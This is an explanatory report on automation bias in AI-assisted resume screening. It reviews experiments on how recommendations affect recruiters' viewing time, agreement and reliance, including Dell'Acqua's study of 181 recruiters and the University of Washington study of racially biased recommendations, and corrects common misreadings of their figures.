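# Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Resume Screening: Viewing Time, Reliance and Human Oversight

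## What is automation bias, and how can it enter resume screening?

In resume screening, an employer reviews job applications and decides which applicants to consider further. Many employers now use software that recommends some applicants over others, while a recruiter or manager makes the final decision. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated cues, such as these recommendations, instead of seeking out and weighing information oneself. Researchers first described it in aviation and healthcare. It matters in hiring because employers and some laws depend on human reviewers to catch the software's mistakes.

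### From application to shortlist

Suppose someone applies for a job as a payroll manager through an online job board. Before the employer sees the application, the job board may use machine learning to decide whether to recommend the applicant, as platforms such as LinkedIn and ZipRecruiter do (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020, *Hiring as Exploration*). The application then enters the employer's applicant tracking system, which in its basic form only records who has applied. Many versions also let the recruiter filter out resumes that lack an advertised requirement, such as a payroll qualification. Newer tools use data on past hiring and performance to predict how well the applicant would suit the role.

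A person then reviews the application. The reviewer may be a recruiter, a human resources (HR) manager or the hiring manager who will supervise the new employee; *Algorithmic Hiring in Practice* (Li, Lassiter and colleagues, 2021) describes all three as possible participants in screening. In the payroll example, a recruiter opens the application, sees the software's output beside the resume, and either shortlists or rejects the applicant. Greenhouse, a company that sells hiring software, surveyed 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries and found that one in 20 applications reaches an interview, according to The Irish Times' *Just one in 20 job applications gets as far the interview stage* (2026).

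This arrangement, in which a person reviews the output and can change it before it takes effect, is usually called a human in the loop. How much the person reviews depends on less visible choices, including how the filter is set and how far down a ranked list the recruiter reads. If she stops at the fiftieth name, the ranking has in effect rejected the fifty-first applicant. Li, Raymond and Bergman note that algorithms rarely make the final hiring decision, but that employers mostly use them at the start of the hiring process, where most applicants drop out.

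A recommendation here means any output that indicates which applicants to favour. A tick or cross is a plain verdict, while a score leaves the reviewer to decide what counts as high enough. A ranked list only compares applicants, so the best of a weak pool still comes first. A written summary may steer the reader through the facts it includes and leaves out, even if it contains no verdict. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, warn that a highly aggregated display of suitability may encourage shallow processing of the underlying information. Participants in their hiring experiment could edit the software's scores, so every disagreement left a record, whereas a recruiter who never opens a low-ranked file leaves none.

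### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias is standardly defined, following work by the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, as the use of "automated cues as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Heuristics are mental shortcuts that often work but can fail. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on this research, Skitka distinguishes two resulting errors. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong automated directive, either without checking it against other information or despite contradictory information.

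In screening for the payroll job, an omission error would be overlooking a strong applicant whom the software did not flag, perhaps because her resume described the right experience in unusual words. A commission error would be advancing an applicant with a tick beside his name although his resume shows that he lacks the required qualification. The distinction is a little less clear when the display marks every applicant with a tick or a cross. Rejecting a good applicant because of a cross is a commission error, since the reviewer followed an explicit wrong instruction, even though the result for the applicant is the same as if nobody had noticed her.

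Skitka's experiment shows how large the effect can be. Eighty undergraduates did a simulated flight task with 100 events that required a response, and some of them had an automated monitor that announced events and recommended what to do. The monitor failed to announce six events. Participants with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for participants who had no monitor and had to watch the instruments themselves. The monitor gave a wrong directive on six other events, and participants followed an average of 3.92 of these directives, even though the experimenters had told them that the gauges were always accurate and the monitor was not. The group with the monitor still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with about 84, so automation bias does not prove that people would do better without the aid.

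Recruiters have more professional experience than students using a flight simulator, but *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of research on automated aids, concludes that the bias occurs in experts as well as novices, so it is unwise to assume that recruiters are immune. A more serious difference is that simulator participants could check the right answer on gauges, as could the experimenter who counted their errors. A resume offers no such check unless an applicant plainly fails a stated requirement, so researchers who want to count errors in hiring have to construct applicants whose merits are known or use a proxy such as later interview results.

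Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define automation bias more loosely, as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system. This definition does not separate a way of thinking from its result. It is more useful here to reserve "over-reliance" for the result, which means following a wrong recommendation or giving a recommendation more weight than its accuracy justifies.

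People can also err in the opposite direction. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount automated advice, and Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach cite earlier work in which people relied less on algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. Some of the recruiters whom Li, Lassiter and colleagues interviewed in 2020 were reluctant to embrace software that found candidates for them, because they distrusted its data and could not control its matches closely. An aversive reviewer overrides, meaning that he decides against the recommendation, even when the recommendation is the better guide. (If the data really are poor, of course, the reluctance is just good sense.)

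Skitka's participants underestimated their monitor's accuracy but still followed most of its wrong directives. They guessed that about 82 percent of its directives were correct, when the true figure was 94 percent. A recruiter who says she doesn't much trust the software may therefore still follow it, so automation bias is a concern with sceptical reviewers as well as trusting ones.

### Viewing time, agreement and reliance

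Viewing time, agreement and reliance are easy to confuse. Viewing time is how long a reviewer has one candidate's application open or in view, as logged by software or an eye tracker. Agreement means that the reviewer's decision matches the AI's recommendation. Reliance is how much the recommendation changed the decision from what the reviewer would have decided without it.

A recruiter can agree with screening software without relying on it. Suppose two people apply for a payroll job, one with ten years of relevant experience and one with none. The software recommends the experienced applicant and the recruiter picks her, but the recruiter would have picked her from the resumes alone, so there was no reliance. Now suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers choose a certain candidate 70 percent of the time unaided and 80 percent of the time when the software recommends her. They agree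 with the recommendation 80 percent of the time, but reliance is the ten-percentage-point increase over their unaided choices.

An employer's records usually show only how often reviewers agree with the software, and much of that agreement can occur without the software influencing anyone. Lerner and Bergman (2024), in *Are recruiters better than a coin flip at judging resumes?*, had 76 technical recruiters judge software engineers' resumes. Pairs of recruiters who independently judged the same resume agreed 64 percent of the time on whether to interview the candidate. The recruiters said yes to 62 percent of candidates, and at that rate chance alone would produce agreement about 53 percent of the time. Software that judged resumes like another recruiter could therefore match a reviewer's decisions nearly two-thirds of the time without influencing any of them. To measure reliance, a researcher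 has to compare reviewers who see the recommendation with reviewers who do not, or compare the same reviewer's decisions before and after seeing it. Such comparisons underlie a University of Washington finding, reported by HR Dive, that people's choices largely follow biased recommendations (those that favour one demographic group among equally qualified candidates).

Automation bias is one possible explanation for a fall in viewing time. A recruiter may spend five seconds instead of twenty on an applicant with a cross beside his name and reject him, when she would have rejected him anyway. Automation bias can also occur without a fall in viewing time. Skitka's definition of a commission error includes people who see the contradicting evidence and discount it, and their logged viewing times could look like those of careful readers.

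### How long recruiters look without a recommendation

Any claim that recommendations shorten viewing time needs a baseline. The best-known one comes from *Keeping an eye on recruiter behavior* (2012), for which the job site TheLadders tracked the eye movements of 30 professional recruiters over ten weeks. According to the study, they spent about six seconds on their initial "fit/no fit" decision, whereas earlier research based on recruiters' own reports had suggested as much as four to five minutes per resume. Smith's *What recruiters look for on your CV*, which the World Economic Forum republished from Business Insider, brought the figure to a wider public as the time recruiters take to decide whether a candidate is worth an interview.

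Ladders repeated the study six years later and reported an average of 7.4 seconds for the "initial screen." Its *Eye-Tracking Study* (2018) describes two stages. In one, recruiters who did not know they were being timed went through a stack of resumes to pick out potential candidates. In the other, eye-tracking equipment followed recruiters as they read a selection of resumes in a laboratory. The 7.4-second average appears to come from the timed stack, so it is probably not an eye-tracking result. Ladders does not give the number of recruiters. The 2012 publication advertised the company's own resume-writing service.

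Lerner and Bergman found a median of 31 seconds, four or five times as long. Their recruiters had more to do, since they decided whether to interview each engineer and also estimated the probability that the engineer would pass a technical interview. They earned extra money for each accurate prediction. The figure is based on nearly 2,200 evaluations, which makes it the best documented of the three, but it covers one occupation and recruiters with a financial reason to be careful. Six or seven seconds is roughly how long a first glance takes, while 31 seconds reflects a considered judgement under mild incentives. A median is also not directly comparable to an average, because a few very long readings raise an average but barely change a median.

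The median viewing time in these data was 25 seconds for candidates whom the recruiters advanced and 44 seconds for those they rejected. If a recommendation led reviewers to advance more people, the typical viewing time could fall because quick acceptances had replaced slow rejections, even if reviewers read just as carefully. Comparing an employer's logs with the six-second or 31-second figure therefore proves very little. A sound test has to use the same resumes and the same task with and without the recommendation.

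### How many employers use such tools and keep a reviewer

At 31 seconds each, a thousand applications would take a recruiter more than eight and a half hours without a break, which helps explain why employers buy software. It is less clear how many have done so. The most useful recent figure comes from *The State of AI in HR 2026*, for which SHRM, a professional body for human resources, surveyed HR professionals in December 2025. Of those surveyed, 39 percent said their HR function used AI, and 27 percent reported using it in recruiting. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60 percent used AI in HR, compared with 33 percent of those with fewer than 100. The data are unweighted, and SHRM gives the sample as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another. Recruiting also includes tasks such as scheduling interviews and placing job advertisements, so the share whose software recommends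 applicants may be lower than 27 percent.

Companies that sell hiring or resume products report much higher numbers. Resume Genius, which sells resume-building software, polled 1,000 US hiring managers. Bramwell's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* (2026) summarised the results in March, reporting that 79 percent said their companies used AI somewhere in hiring and 35 percent used it to screen or rank applications. In June, Resume Genius' *AI impact on hiring 2026* (2026) put screening at 58 percent. The later survey also included hiring team members who were not managers. Differences in the sample or the questions probably account for most of the increase, since practice can hardly have changed that much in three months. The figures also depend on which tools are counted. Li, Raymond and Bergman cite a 2021 survey in which 94 percent of employers in the US, UK and Germany used some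 automated tool to filter or rank candidates, a description that would include an ordinary keyword filter.

Vendor surveys conflict on whether a person still makes the decision. In the March poll, 32 percent of hiring managers said that AI recommends or ranks candidates and humans make all final decisions, 19 percent said that AI screens out some candidates under rules set by people, and only 6 percent said that it can advance or reject candidates with limited human review. Another survey, reported in HR Tech Feed's *Survey: 1 in 3 Companies Anticipate AI Running Their Entire Hiring Process by 2026*, found that just 26 percent of companies required human oversight of every rejection. Part of the gap may come from how respondents classify a rule-based filter, which one manager might call a human decision and another an automatic rejection. Greenhouse's respondents also seem to have had doubts,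 since 49 percent said they were adding human input at an earlier stage to monitor the AI's decisions.

All of these are answers to questionnaires. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, engaged directly with more than 30 employers and published its findings on 31 March 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many employers who automate parts of recruitment are likely relying on decisions without meaningful human involvement, though the sample is too small to yield a national percentage. The law firm Blake Morgan's *When the computer says no* reports that many of these employers believed AI was only supporting human decisions, when in practice people played a minimal part, above all in shortlisting. An employer with that belief would probably tell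 a pollster in good faith that people make the decisions.

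## Do reviewers spend less time on candidates when AI recommendations are shown?

There is no good evidence yet that they do. Only one experiment appears to have timed professional recruiters on each candidate with and without recommendations. Recruiters with accurate software took about as long per application as those with no software, while those with less accurate software took about 50% longer.

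That experiment is several years old, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the comparison. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) came closest in *No Thoughts Just AI*, recording which candidates 528 participants chose with and without recommendations. Participants judged five resumes together under a four-minute limit, so even with a log of the total time, it would be hard to tell how long they spent on any one candidate. The researchers have released their anonymised data and code, which others could search for timings.

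One reason for the gap is that employers rarely share their records. Aylin Caliskan, that experiment's senior author, says in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that real hiring data are almost impossible to obtain because they are sensitive. Even good records would be hard to interpret, because recruiters often decide for themselves whether to use the recommendations. At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, recruiters can check a list of recommended candidates or search by hand, according to *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), which compares the fairness of the two methods. A recruiter might ignore the list when a vacancy is unusual, and unusual vacancies probably take longer to fill anyway. Recruiters who used the list might therefore be faster even if the list saved them no time.

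### An experiment with 181 recruiters

Random assignment solves that problem because chance alone decides who sees the recommendations. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters with at least a year of HR experience through an online freelance platform. They reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering position and decided whom to interview. He paid them their usual hourly rate, which averaged about $40, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

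Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international OECD survey that tests adults' skills, including mathematics, so that he could tell which decisions were correct. He told the recruiters to judge candidates only on mathematical ability, because the job required a lot of mathematics and the client would consider everything else separately. A decision was correct if the recruiter chose to interview someone whose test score was above a set threshold, or rejected someone whose score was below it.

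Dell'Acqua randomly divided the recruiters into four groups of 45 or 46. One group had no AI. Another had "perfect" recommendations, which he took from the test scores. A third had "good" software that was right about 85 percent of the time, and the last had "bad" software that was right about 75 percent of the time. Software engineers had written the programs behind the good and bad recommendations for an earlier study. The bad software combined two programs that had ranked in the middle of that field, so it was mediocre rather than bad. He told the recruiters in each AI group how accurate their software was.

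The recruiters saw one application at a time. The screen first showed only the candidate's name and buttons that opened sections of the resume, and the website recorded clicks and time in seconds. All the recruiters judged the first four applications without AI and the next eight with whatever software their group had. To help them get used to the task and the software, they were told after each of these twelve whether they had been right. The main results come from the remaining 32 applications, which they judged without feedback. Dell'Acqua left out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, which leaves 162 recruiters and 5,184 decisions. He reports that including the 19 gives consistent results, which is reassuring because excluding inattentive recruiters could bias a study of attention.

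The table shows the results from Dell'Acqua for every group. Each AI group's figure is the no-AI average plus the estimated difference from that average, shown in brackets. An asterisk marks a difference that is statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

| Group | Recommendations followed | Seconds per application | Clicks per application | Correct decisions | Accuracy score (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
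| No AI | – | 20.2 | 8.1 | 72.3% | 7.08 |
| Perfect AI | 85% | 18.8 (−1.4) | 8.1 (+0.1) | 84.8% (+12.5*) | 7.84 (+0.76*) |
| Good AI (about 85% accurate) | 74% | 18.8 (−1.4) | 8.2 (+0.2) | 74.4% (+2.1) | 7.16 (+0.08) |
| Bad AI (about 75% accurate) | 53% | 30.2 (+10.0*) | 8.7 (+0.7) | 75.4% (+3.1*) | 7.37 (+0.29*) |

### AI against no AI, and better AI against worse AI

For an employer about to introduce screening software, the relevant comparison is between recruiters with AI and recruiters without it. The good software reduced viewing time by an estimated 1.4 seconds out of 20.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The standard error is 1.7 seconds, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 4.8 seconds less (a fall of nearly a quarter) to 2.0 seconds more (a rise of a tenth). The perfect software gave almost the same estimate and interval.

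This is weak evidence of no effect, because the experiment was too small to detect a modest one. With a standard error of 1.7 seconds, Dell'Acqua had the conventional 80 percent chance of detecting a fall only if it was about five seconds or more. To have the same chance of detecting a fall of 1.4 seconds, he would have needed roughly eleven times as many recruiters. Saving 1.4 seconds per application would save 23 minutes over a thousand applications, which may not matter much to an employer. A fall of four seconds would matter, and the experiment could have missed it.

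Recruiters who used the bad software, by contrast, spent about ten seconds longer on each application than recruiters without AI, with a confidence interval of roughly 4.5 to 15.6 seconds. When Dell'Acqua adjusted for the recruiters' experience and their accuracy on the first four applications, the difference shrank only slightly, to 8.8 seconds.

For an employer thinking of replacing its current software with something better, the relevant comparison is between recruiters with good software and those with bad software. Recruiters with the good software spent 11.5 seconds less per application, a statistically significant difference. Dell'Acqua's title refers to this difference, which he had predicted from a formal model in which people put in less effort as their software improves.

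Most of the 11.5-second difference between recruiters with good and bad software arose because those with the bad software slowed down. The phrase "falling asleep at the wheel" instead suggests that good software made recruiters less attentive than they would have been by themselves. Dell'Acqua writes that recruiters with perfect recommendations spent less time than the no-AI group. The estimate points that way but is not statistically significant. Secondhand accounts can mislead more. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins writes that recruiters with high-quality AI spent less time and effort on each resume, which a reader could reasonably take to mean less than without any AI.

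It is also uncertain whether the quality of the recommendations caused the slowdown. Dell'Acqua told one group that its software was right in about 85 percent of cases and told the other that its software was right in about 75 percent. The second group may have slowed down because of the number in the instructions, the mistakes they saw the software make during the eight practice applications, or both. A recruiter who uses equally mediocre software without being told its error rate might not slow down.

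### Clicks, accuracy and experience

Recruiters without AI clicked about eight times per application. Every other group was within one click of that, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The recruiters with the bad software therefore seem to have opened about as many sections as everyone else and spent longer on them. They may have been reading more closely, or trying to reconcile what they read with a recommendation they did not trust. Dell'Acqua describes them as exerting more effort, but the evidence for this is almost entirely the timings.

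The clicks are also some evidence against the idea that recruiters with good software stopped looking. If they had been accepting recommendations without reading, one would expect them to open fewer sections, and they did not. (Clicking on a section is not the same as reading it, of course. A recruiter can open eight sections in a few seconds out of habit.)

All three kinds of software raised accuracy, though the increase with the good software was too small to rule out chance. Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters made better decisions with the bad software than with the good software. On yes-or-no decisions, recruiters with the bad software were right 75.4 percent of the time and those with the good software 74.4 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The conclusion rests on a ten-point score that also counts the recruiter's confidence, where the difference is borderline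 (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments). This evidence is too weak to justify an employer buying worse software.

This result gets less attention, but recruiters with the good software were right about 74 percent of the time, while the software itself was right about 85 percent of the time. If they had accepted every recommendation, they would have scored about ten points higher. Dell'Acqua told recruiters with perfect recommendations that the software was right more than 99 percent of the time, but they still overrode it in about 15 percent of cases, and were wrong every time they did. This looks more like algorithm aversion than automation bias. Both may have been at work, with recruiters overriding some correct recommendations and accepting some wrong ones, but we can't tell from the averages how much of each there was.

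Dell'Acqua tried to estimate whether following the software more often lowered accuracy by comparing only the good and bad groups. For yes-or-no decisions, the estimated loss is 4 percentage points with a standard error of nearly 8, which is too imprecise to be useful. For the ten-point score, the estimated loss is significant only at the 10 percent level. The method also assumes that the two groups' accuracy differed only because one followed its software more often, which is doubtful because one group also had better recommendations.

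The table's shares of recommendations followed measure agreement, not reliance, and the share for the bad software is surprisingly low. If their mistakes were unrelated, an unaided recruiter who is right 72 percent of the time and a program that is right 75 percent of the time would agree on about 61 percent of candidates. The recruiters who could see the program's recommendations agreed with only 53 percent of them. Some may have reacted against software they had been warned about, but Dell'Acqua does not discuss this.

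He argues that experienced recruiters drove the benefits of the bad software. It raised the share of correct decisions by 3.1 percentage points among recruiters who said they had considerable HR experience, compared with 0.4 points among the rest. But only 49 recruiters were less experienced, spread across four groups, and the uncertainty around the two estimates is larger than the difference between them. Viewing time with the bad software rose by similar amounts, 10.9 seconds for experienced recruiters and 9.2 seconds for less experienced ones. It rose by 16 seconds for recruiters who had used AI advice in recruiting before and 7 seconds for those who had not, but this difference could also be due to chance.

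The HBS AI Institute, at Harvard Business School, cites Dell'Acqua's experiment as a working paper from 2022, and Collins described it as "as yet unpublished" but expected a good journal to take it. Dell'Acqua registered his hypotheses and main analyses before he contacted any recruiter, which limits the scope for picking favourable results afterwards, although the registration was still under embargo when he wrote the paper. None of the other hiring experiments discussed here, including the one by Wilson and colleagues, replicated his design. His timings therefore come from one sample of freelancers, who judged a single skill for a client they did not know, using software that predates today's language models.

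### Which applicants reviewers open

Dell'Acqua's recruiters had to deal with each application before they could see the next. Many real systems instead show a ranked list and let the reviewer choose whom to open. *The application of AI in digital HRM* (Malin, Fleiß and colleagues, 2024) studied this situation with 93 participants, about 90 percent of whom were students, most of them psychology students. The participants acted as recruiters and used a clickable dashboard that they believed showed an AI's assessment of ten applicants.

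The dashboard had three levels. The opening page ranked all ten applicants by their fit to the job and listed a few keywords from each resume. Clicking an applicant opened a second level with details of their education, abilities and personality, and from there participants could open a third, which held the applicant's chat with a chatbot. Participants had up to ten minutes to choose and rank the best five applicants for a job as head of marketing, and then up to ten more to do the same for the manager of a psychosocial facility. In each task the researchers had deliberately misplaced three applicants, two too high and one too low, and participants could not find these errors from the opening page alone.

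In 31 of the 186 completed tasks, or one in six, the participant chose five applicants without opening anyone's details. Thirteen people did this in both tasks and five more in the first only. None of them made an error-free selection, as expected, since the information needed to find the errors was on pages they never opened.

The other participants concentrated on the top of the list. Malin and colleagues identified the applicant whose details each participant opened most often. In the first task, this was the top-ranked applicant for 36 participants. If rank had made no difference, any given applicant would have been opened most often by about nine participants at most. In the second task, 20 participants opened the top-ranked applicant's details most often. In both tasks, the applicants ranked eighth to tenth again drew less attention.

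Malin and colleagues interpret this as status quo bias, a tendency to stick with an option that someone has already selected. The pattern fits, but it has other possible causes. People often start at the top of any list, and reviewers choosing five people out of ten have good reason to look most closely at those who seem strongest. Because every participant saw the AI's ranking, and no comparison group saw the same ten applicants in random order, we cannot tell how much of the unevenness the ranking caused or whether it led participants to open fewer pages.

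The researchers also found that participants who spread their views more evenly across applicants made better selections. They attribute part of this to the number of second-level pages these participants opened. Opening more chatbot conversations was not associated with better selections. Since participants chose how to search, the more conscientious ones may have both spread their views more evenly and made better selections.

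Before the tasks, Malin and colleagues warned a third of the participants that the system could make errors. They told another third that, under European data protection law, they were responsible for their decisions and would have to justify them afterwards, though in the end nobody had to. The remaining third received only basic information about the dashboard. Neither message changed the relationship between how evenly participants searched and how well they selected, which Malin and colleagues stress in their summary. However, participants who had read the error warning opened significantly more pages at both the second and third levels, including about one and a half more chatbot conversations. The message about responsibility had no such effect.

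All these results are based on page views, so a participant who opens a page twice for two seconds counts as more thorough than one who reads it once for a minute. The dashboard's logs also recorded when each participant opened each page. Viewing times should be calculable from these records, but the published analysis does not include them.

### What can distort a time comparison

Practice is probably the most common problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers take 30 seconds per resume while they are learning a new screen and 20 seconds once they know it. If the task without AI always comes first, the task with AI will look 10 seconds faster even if the recommendations have no effect. Dell'Acqua's recruiters all judged their first four applications without AI, so comparing those four with the later ones would have had this flaw. He avoided it by comparing different recruiters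 at the same stage.

His data also give some idea of how long practice effects last. Over the final 32 applications, recruiters without AI averaged 20.3 seconds in the first half and 20.1 in the second, so they had more or less stopped getting faster after twelve practice applications. Recruiters with the bad software went from about 33 seconds to about 28. The figures are too imprecise to show whether the extra time was shrinking, but if it was, an experiment that lasts less than an hour may overstate how much time mediocre software would add after a month of use.

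A researcher can instead have each reviewer work both with and without recommendations, in random order. This removes differences in natural reading speed, which are a large part of why Dell'Acqua's estimates are so imprecise. But the first task can affect the second. Someone who has just spent twenty minutes checking software that makes mistakes may then read more suspiciously without it.

A tight time limit can hide an effect, because reviewers use all the time they have whether or not they see recommendations. Recommendations then change only how reviewers divide their time, which the total does not show. Dell'Acqua's recruiters had an hour for 44 applications, which would take only about 15 minutes at 20 seconds each, so the limit is very unlikely to have rushed anyone. Participants in Malin and colleagues' experiment could finish before their ten minutes were up, and those who opened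 no details presumably did.

Time pressure may also change how AI recommendations affect reviewers. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in computational pathology, where software helps specialists interpret images of tissue. AI improved performance overall, but automation bias occurred in about 7 percent of cases. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, but it seemed to make it more serious, since performance fell further than time pressure alone would explain. Recruiting differs from pathology, but the result is a reason not to assume that an experiment without deadlines shows how recruiters behave when they have many applications to review quickly.

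Logs also keep counting time when the reviewer stops reading, for example to answer the phone. Imagine a recruiter who reads 99 applications for 20 seconds each and leaves the hundredth open during a ten-minute break. Her average rises from 20 seconds to nearly 26, although she read nothing more carefully. Researchers can deal with this by using the median, stopping the clock when the mouse and keyboard are still, or capping the time per page. Dell'Acqua reports averages and mentions no rule for idle pages, but idle pages are unlikely to explain his main result. About 40 recruiters with the bad software judged 32 applications each. To raise their average by ten seconds, they would have needed more than twenty extra ten-minute breaks between them, during a job that was supposed to take an hour.

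Recommendations also take time to read, and a page timer cannot separate that time from time spent on the application. If a reviewer spends 20 seconds on an application both with and without AI, but three of the seconds with AI go on the score and its explanation, she spends 15 percent less time on the application itself and the log shows no change. The small and uncertain fall among Dell'Acqua's recruiters with good software could therefore hide a larger fall in the time they spent on resumes. With the bad software, some of the extra ten seconds may have gone on the recommendation rather than the resume. Reading the recommendation cannot account for all ten, because the recruiters with good software also had recommendations to read and took no longer than the group without AI. An eye tracker could measure the two kinds of reading separately.

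The average viewing time can stay the same even if some candidates get much less time. Without recommendations, a reviewer might spend 20 seconds on each of ten applicants. With them, she might spend 30 seconds on each of the five with a tick and 10 on each of the five with a cross. Her average is still 20 seconds, but the applicants with a cross get half as much time as before. If the software has wrongly given one of them a cross, she is now less likely to notice. Dell'Acqua reports average times for each group of recruiters but does not separate recommended applicants from the rest, so his figures cannot rule out such a shift.

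The problem is worse with a ranked list, because some applicants may get no time at all, and systems often log time only for applications that someone opens. If a recruiter used to open a hundred applications for 20 seconds each and now opens only the top forty, for 25 seconds each, her average logged time per application rises by a quarter, although the average across all hundred applicants falls by half.

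## How far do reviewers' choices follow the recommendations?

Reviewers follow recommendations closely when the candidates are equally qualified, and less closely when the resumes give them a reason to disagree. In the largest experiment, by Wilson and colleagues, software that recommended only White candidates for high-status jobs raised the probability of a mostly White shortlist from 49 to 90 percent. French professionals who received wrong advice from an algorithm preferred the weaker of two applicants 55 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for those who received no advice. German-speaking participants who could edit the software's scores removed only part of a penalty against Turkish applicants.

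None of the three experiments reports how long participants looked at each candidate, so they are evidence about reliance and not about viewing time.

### The University of Washington experiment

Wilson and colleagues recruited 575 US adults through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in online research, and presented the results in October 2025. Participants received $8.65 for about 25 minutes, and 528 of them provided usable data. In the instructions, the researchers said they had developed new AI tools for hiring and wanted to know which ones behaved most like human decision makers and whether the tools made hiring more efficient. Participants learned only afterwards that the study was about bias.

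In each of four screening trials, participants read a short job description and five resumes, and had four minutes to choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were White men, and two were men from one other group (Black, Hispanic or Asian). The resumes indicated race through names and memberships, such as a post as treasurer of an Asian student union. These four candidates were about equally qualified. The fifth candidate's experience was in a different occupation, so anyone who chose him had probably not paid attention.

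The experiment covered 16 occupations. Eight were high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner and sales engineer, with average salaries of roughly $110,000 to $135,000. The other eight were low-status jobs, such as housekeeper and usher, that paid roughly $30,000 to $35,000. Each participant screened for only one of the two kinds of job.

The first trial had no recommendations. In the other three, which came in random order, a green tick or a red cross appeared beside each candidate. A neutral list ticked one White and one non-White candidate. A severely biased list ticked both candidates from one group and neither from the other. A moderately biased list favoured one group at a rate the researchers had measured in real language models, or favoured the other group at the same rate. To measure these rates, they had three models rank about 16,000 versions of the resumes and counted how many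 from each group were in the top tenth. For high-status jobs, for example, 83.5 percent of the top resumes had White names when the comparison group was Black.

The researchers simulated the AI recommendations, rather than having a model assess the candidates during the experiment, so that they could control exactly how biased each list was. Half of the participants took an implicit association test, which measures unconscious associations, before the screening, and the other half took it afterwards.

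Participants had to choose three people, and two candidates from each group were qualified, so every valid selection contained either two White candidates and one non-White candidate or the reverse. Wilson and colleagues used a regression model to estimate the probability of a White majority. The table gives their estimates, with the change from the no-AI trial in percentage points. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change at the 5 percent level.

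| Recommendations | White majority, high-status jobs | Change | White majority, low-status jobs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3% | – | 41.4% | – |
| Neutral | 48.8% | −0.5 | 53.7% | +12.3 |
| Mostly White candidates | 75.0% | +25.7* | 70.4% | +29.0* |
| Mostly non-White candidates | 25.0% | −24.3* | 22.7% | −18.7 |
| Only White candidates | 90.4% | +41.1* | 84.8% | +43.4* |
| Only non-White candidates | 9.3% | −40.0* | 13.8% | −27.6* |

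Participants' choices shifted toward whichever group the software favoured, with no detectable difference according to whether the non-White candidates were Black, Hispanic or Asian. When the software was severely biased, it favoured one group every time, and participants chose that group somewhat less often than the software did.

With moderately biased lists, participants favoured a group about as often as the recommendations did. For high-status jobs, when the lists were biased towards White candidates, they favoured them in about 74 percent of trials, and participants chose a White majority in 75 percent. Wilson and colleagues call this very close adherence because the two rates did not differ significantly. But the totals suggest that each moderate estimate rests on only about 70 usable trials, which gives a margin of error of around ten percentage points. Similar overall rates also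 do not prove that participants followed the recommendations in each trial. If the software favours White candidates in 74 trials out of 100 and people do so in 75, they could disagree in as many as 51. That much disagreement is unlikely, because the severely biased lists always favoured the same group and participants followed them most of the time.

Wilson and colleagues always put the no-AI trial first so that earlier recommendations could not influence unaided choices. This is a weakness because participants were then also new to the task. The neutral list is a useful check because it was shuffled among the biased ones. For high-status jobs, the no-AI and neutral baselines are almost identical, so practice cannot plausibly explain a swing of 40 points.

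For low-status jobs, the two baselines (the no-AI trial and the neutral list) differ by 12 points. That difference is not statistically significant, but it changes which direction of bias has the larger effect. Lists that recommended only White candidates had the larger effect relative to the no-AI trial (43 points versus 28), while lists that recommended only non-White candidates had the larger effect relative to the neutral list (40 points versus 31). We therefore can't tell which kind of bias people follow more readily for these jobs.

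The paper's summary that people without AI chose White and non-White candidates equally also fits the high-status jobs better than the low-status ones. For low-status jobs, these participants chose a White majority only 41 percent of the time. The regression results in the appendix imply a margin of error of about seven points, so they probably leaned slightly towards non-White candidates for these jobs.

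### What the 90 percent figure means

When a severely biased list recommended candidates for a high-status job, a participant's three choices favoured the same racial group as the list about 90 percent of the time. In *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) report that participants chose mostly White candidates 90.4 percent of the time when the software favoured White candidates, and mostly non-White candidates 90.7 percent of the time when it favoured non-White candidates.

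Other accounts present this as the rate at which people followed the AI's recommendations. The headline of Norton (2026), *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, is wrong on two points, since the participants were not recruiters and the figure is not the share of recommendations they followed. The article itself is more careful, and says that reviewers followed the software's racial preference up to 90 percent of the time. The confusion may have begun with a University of Washington news release, which said that choices "followed the AI picks around 90% of the time" in cases of severe bias. It also appears in the research literature, where *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) attributes the 90 percent to moderately biased AI, for which the figure was about 75 percent.

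On severely biased lists, 90.4 percent of participants chose both ticked candidates, but the share of individual recommendations they followed was lower and can be calculated from the design. Each list had two ticks and three crosses, and participants had to choose three people. They therefore had to choose at least one candidate with a cross, and could follow at most four of the five marks. Participants who chose both ticked candidates followed four marks, and those who chose only one followed two. Across all participants, this averages to about 76 percent of marks followed.

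If we count only the ticks, the share is higher than 90 percent. Participants chose about 95 percent of the White candidates whom the severe list recommended for high-status jobs. But they would have chosen about 75 percent of the same candidates without any software, because there were three places for four qualified people.

Reliance, which none of these percentages measures, was 41 percentage points for high-status jobs when the software recommended only White candidates. About half of the unaided selections already had a White majority and could not move further in that direction. If no one reacted against the software, it reversed about four in five of the rest. This is a very strong effect, even without the misleading version of the 90 percent figure.

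### Equal candidates and unequal outcomes

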